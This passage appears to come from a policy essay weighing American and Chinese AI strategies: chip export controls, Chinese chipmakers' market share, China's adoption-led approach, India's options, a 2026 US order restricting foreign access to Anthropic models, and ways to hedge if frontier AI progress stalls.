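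A bigger worry is that export controls help China's chip industry. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology at Brookings, testified to Congress that the controls slow China's AI now but may speed up its chipmaking in the long run. Chan (2026) points out in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one to two years.

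Market share exaggerates Chinese chipmakers' progress, because it rises even without better chips when Washington stops their main competitor from selling its best chips in China. Chinese factories still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, so they print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, and more of their chips fail. Still, the direction Chan describes is plausible, and it means that slowing China today may reduce American leverage in the 2030s.

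Washington would find it hard to undo a mistake in either direction on selling AI chips to China. If it sells them and AI turns out to be decisive, it can't take them back. If it refuses and AI progress levels off, it can offer to sell later, but Chinese buyers may have switched to Huawei for good by then. Selling is the worse mistake if AI is about to speed up AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic make that possibility harder to dismiss than it was when the H200 decision was made.

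### Strategies built on adoption

Chan says Chinese policymakers mostly want AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services. The national AI Plus program promotes this, and developers help by releasing open-weight models that cost little to run. China also has unusual strengths in putting AI into machines. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and according to Graylin it accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

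The United States, by contrast, has invested mostly in frontier AI. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Graylin compares American and Chinese AI strategy to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In this analogy, America hunts the stag of superintelligence by itself and risks catching nothing, while China collects hares. The analogy has an important flaw, because an American company doesn't need China's help to build a better model. It fits safety better, because neither country can make advanced AI safe for itself if the other is reckless.

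China's strategy depends on good-enough models doing most of the useful work and on its developers being able to keep copying the rest. If the most valuable jobs keep moving to the frontier, Chinese companies will be very good at work that is no longer the most valuable, and their developers may find the newest methods harder to copy as American labs become more secretive. The government has hedged against this risk with its enormous effort to make chips. Adoption also requires compute. DeepSeek had to limit its free chatbot in November, and putting AI in every factory and hospital would need far more capacity than a chatbot does.

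India has less compute than China and no comparable chip industry. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, has proposed that it leave the largest models to Silicon Valley and focus on smaller models and applications for its own population. This plan makes good use of scarce money if models are becoming interchangeable. A tax office or a clinic needs a system that works in the local language, and would gain little from another 10% on a mathematics test.

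Such a strategy also assumes that foreigners will keep supplying the models, an assumption that was tested in June 2026. On June 12, Graylin and Rosenwasser report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't determine its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anybody could download it. Z.ai must have had the model ready before the order, but the order gave it a strong selling point. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision.

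For a country like India, the obvious safeguard is to use open-weight models and have enough chips at home to run its most important services. This would not help with work that only the newest closed models can do. If that work became a large part of the economy, India would have to pay whatever American labs charged and accept whatever conditions the US government set. In the meantime, it could at least keep training engineers and digitizing records, which would be useful whichever models it ended up with.

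### If the bet on the frontier fails

Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the biggest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion in 2026, and cite projections of more than $1 trillion for 2027. If returns to scale flattened or customers settled for cheap models, investors would lose much of that money and the stock market would fall. The data centers would keep some of their value, because those built for training can also run models for customers. The United States could still use more AI than any other country, provided that its companies had found enough uses for it.

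To guard against that outcome at low cost, Chan wants the US government to speed up permits for power plants and grid connections, reward American companies for releasing strong open-weight models, and give university researchers more compute. More power and open models would help the country spread AI through its economy if frontier progress stalled, and the extra power would be just as useful for training if progress continued. Academic research would take longer to produce results, but it might lead to a method that needs less compute, which would also benefit countries with fewer chips.
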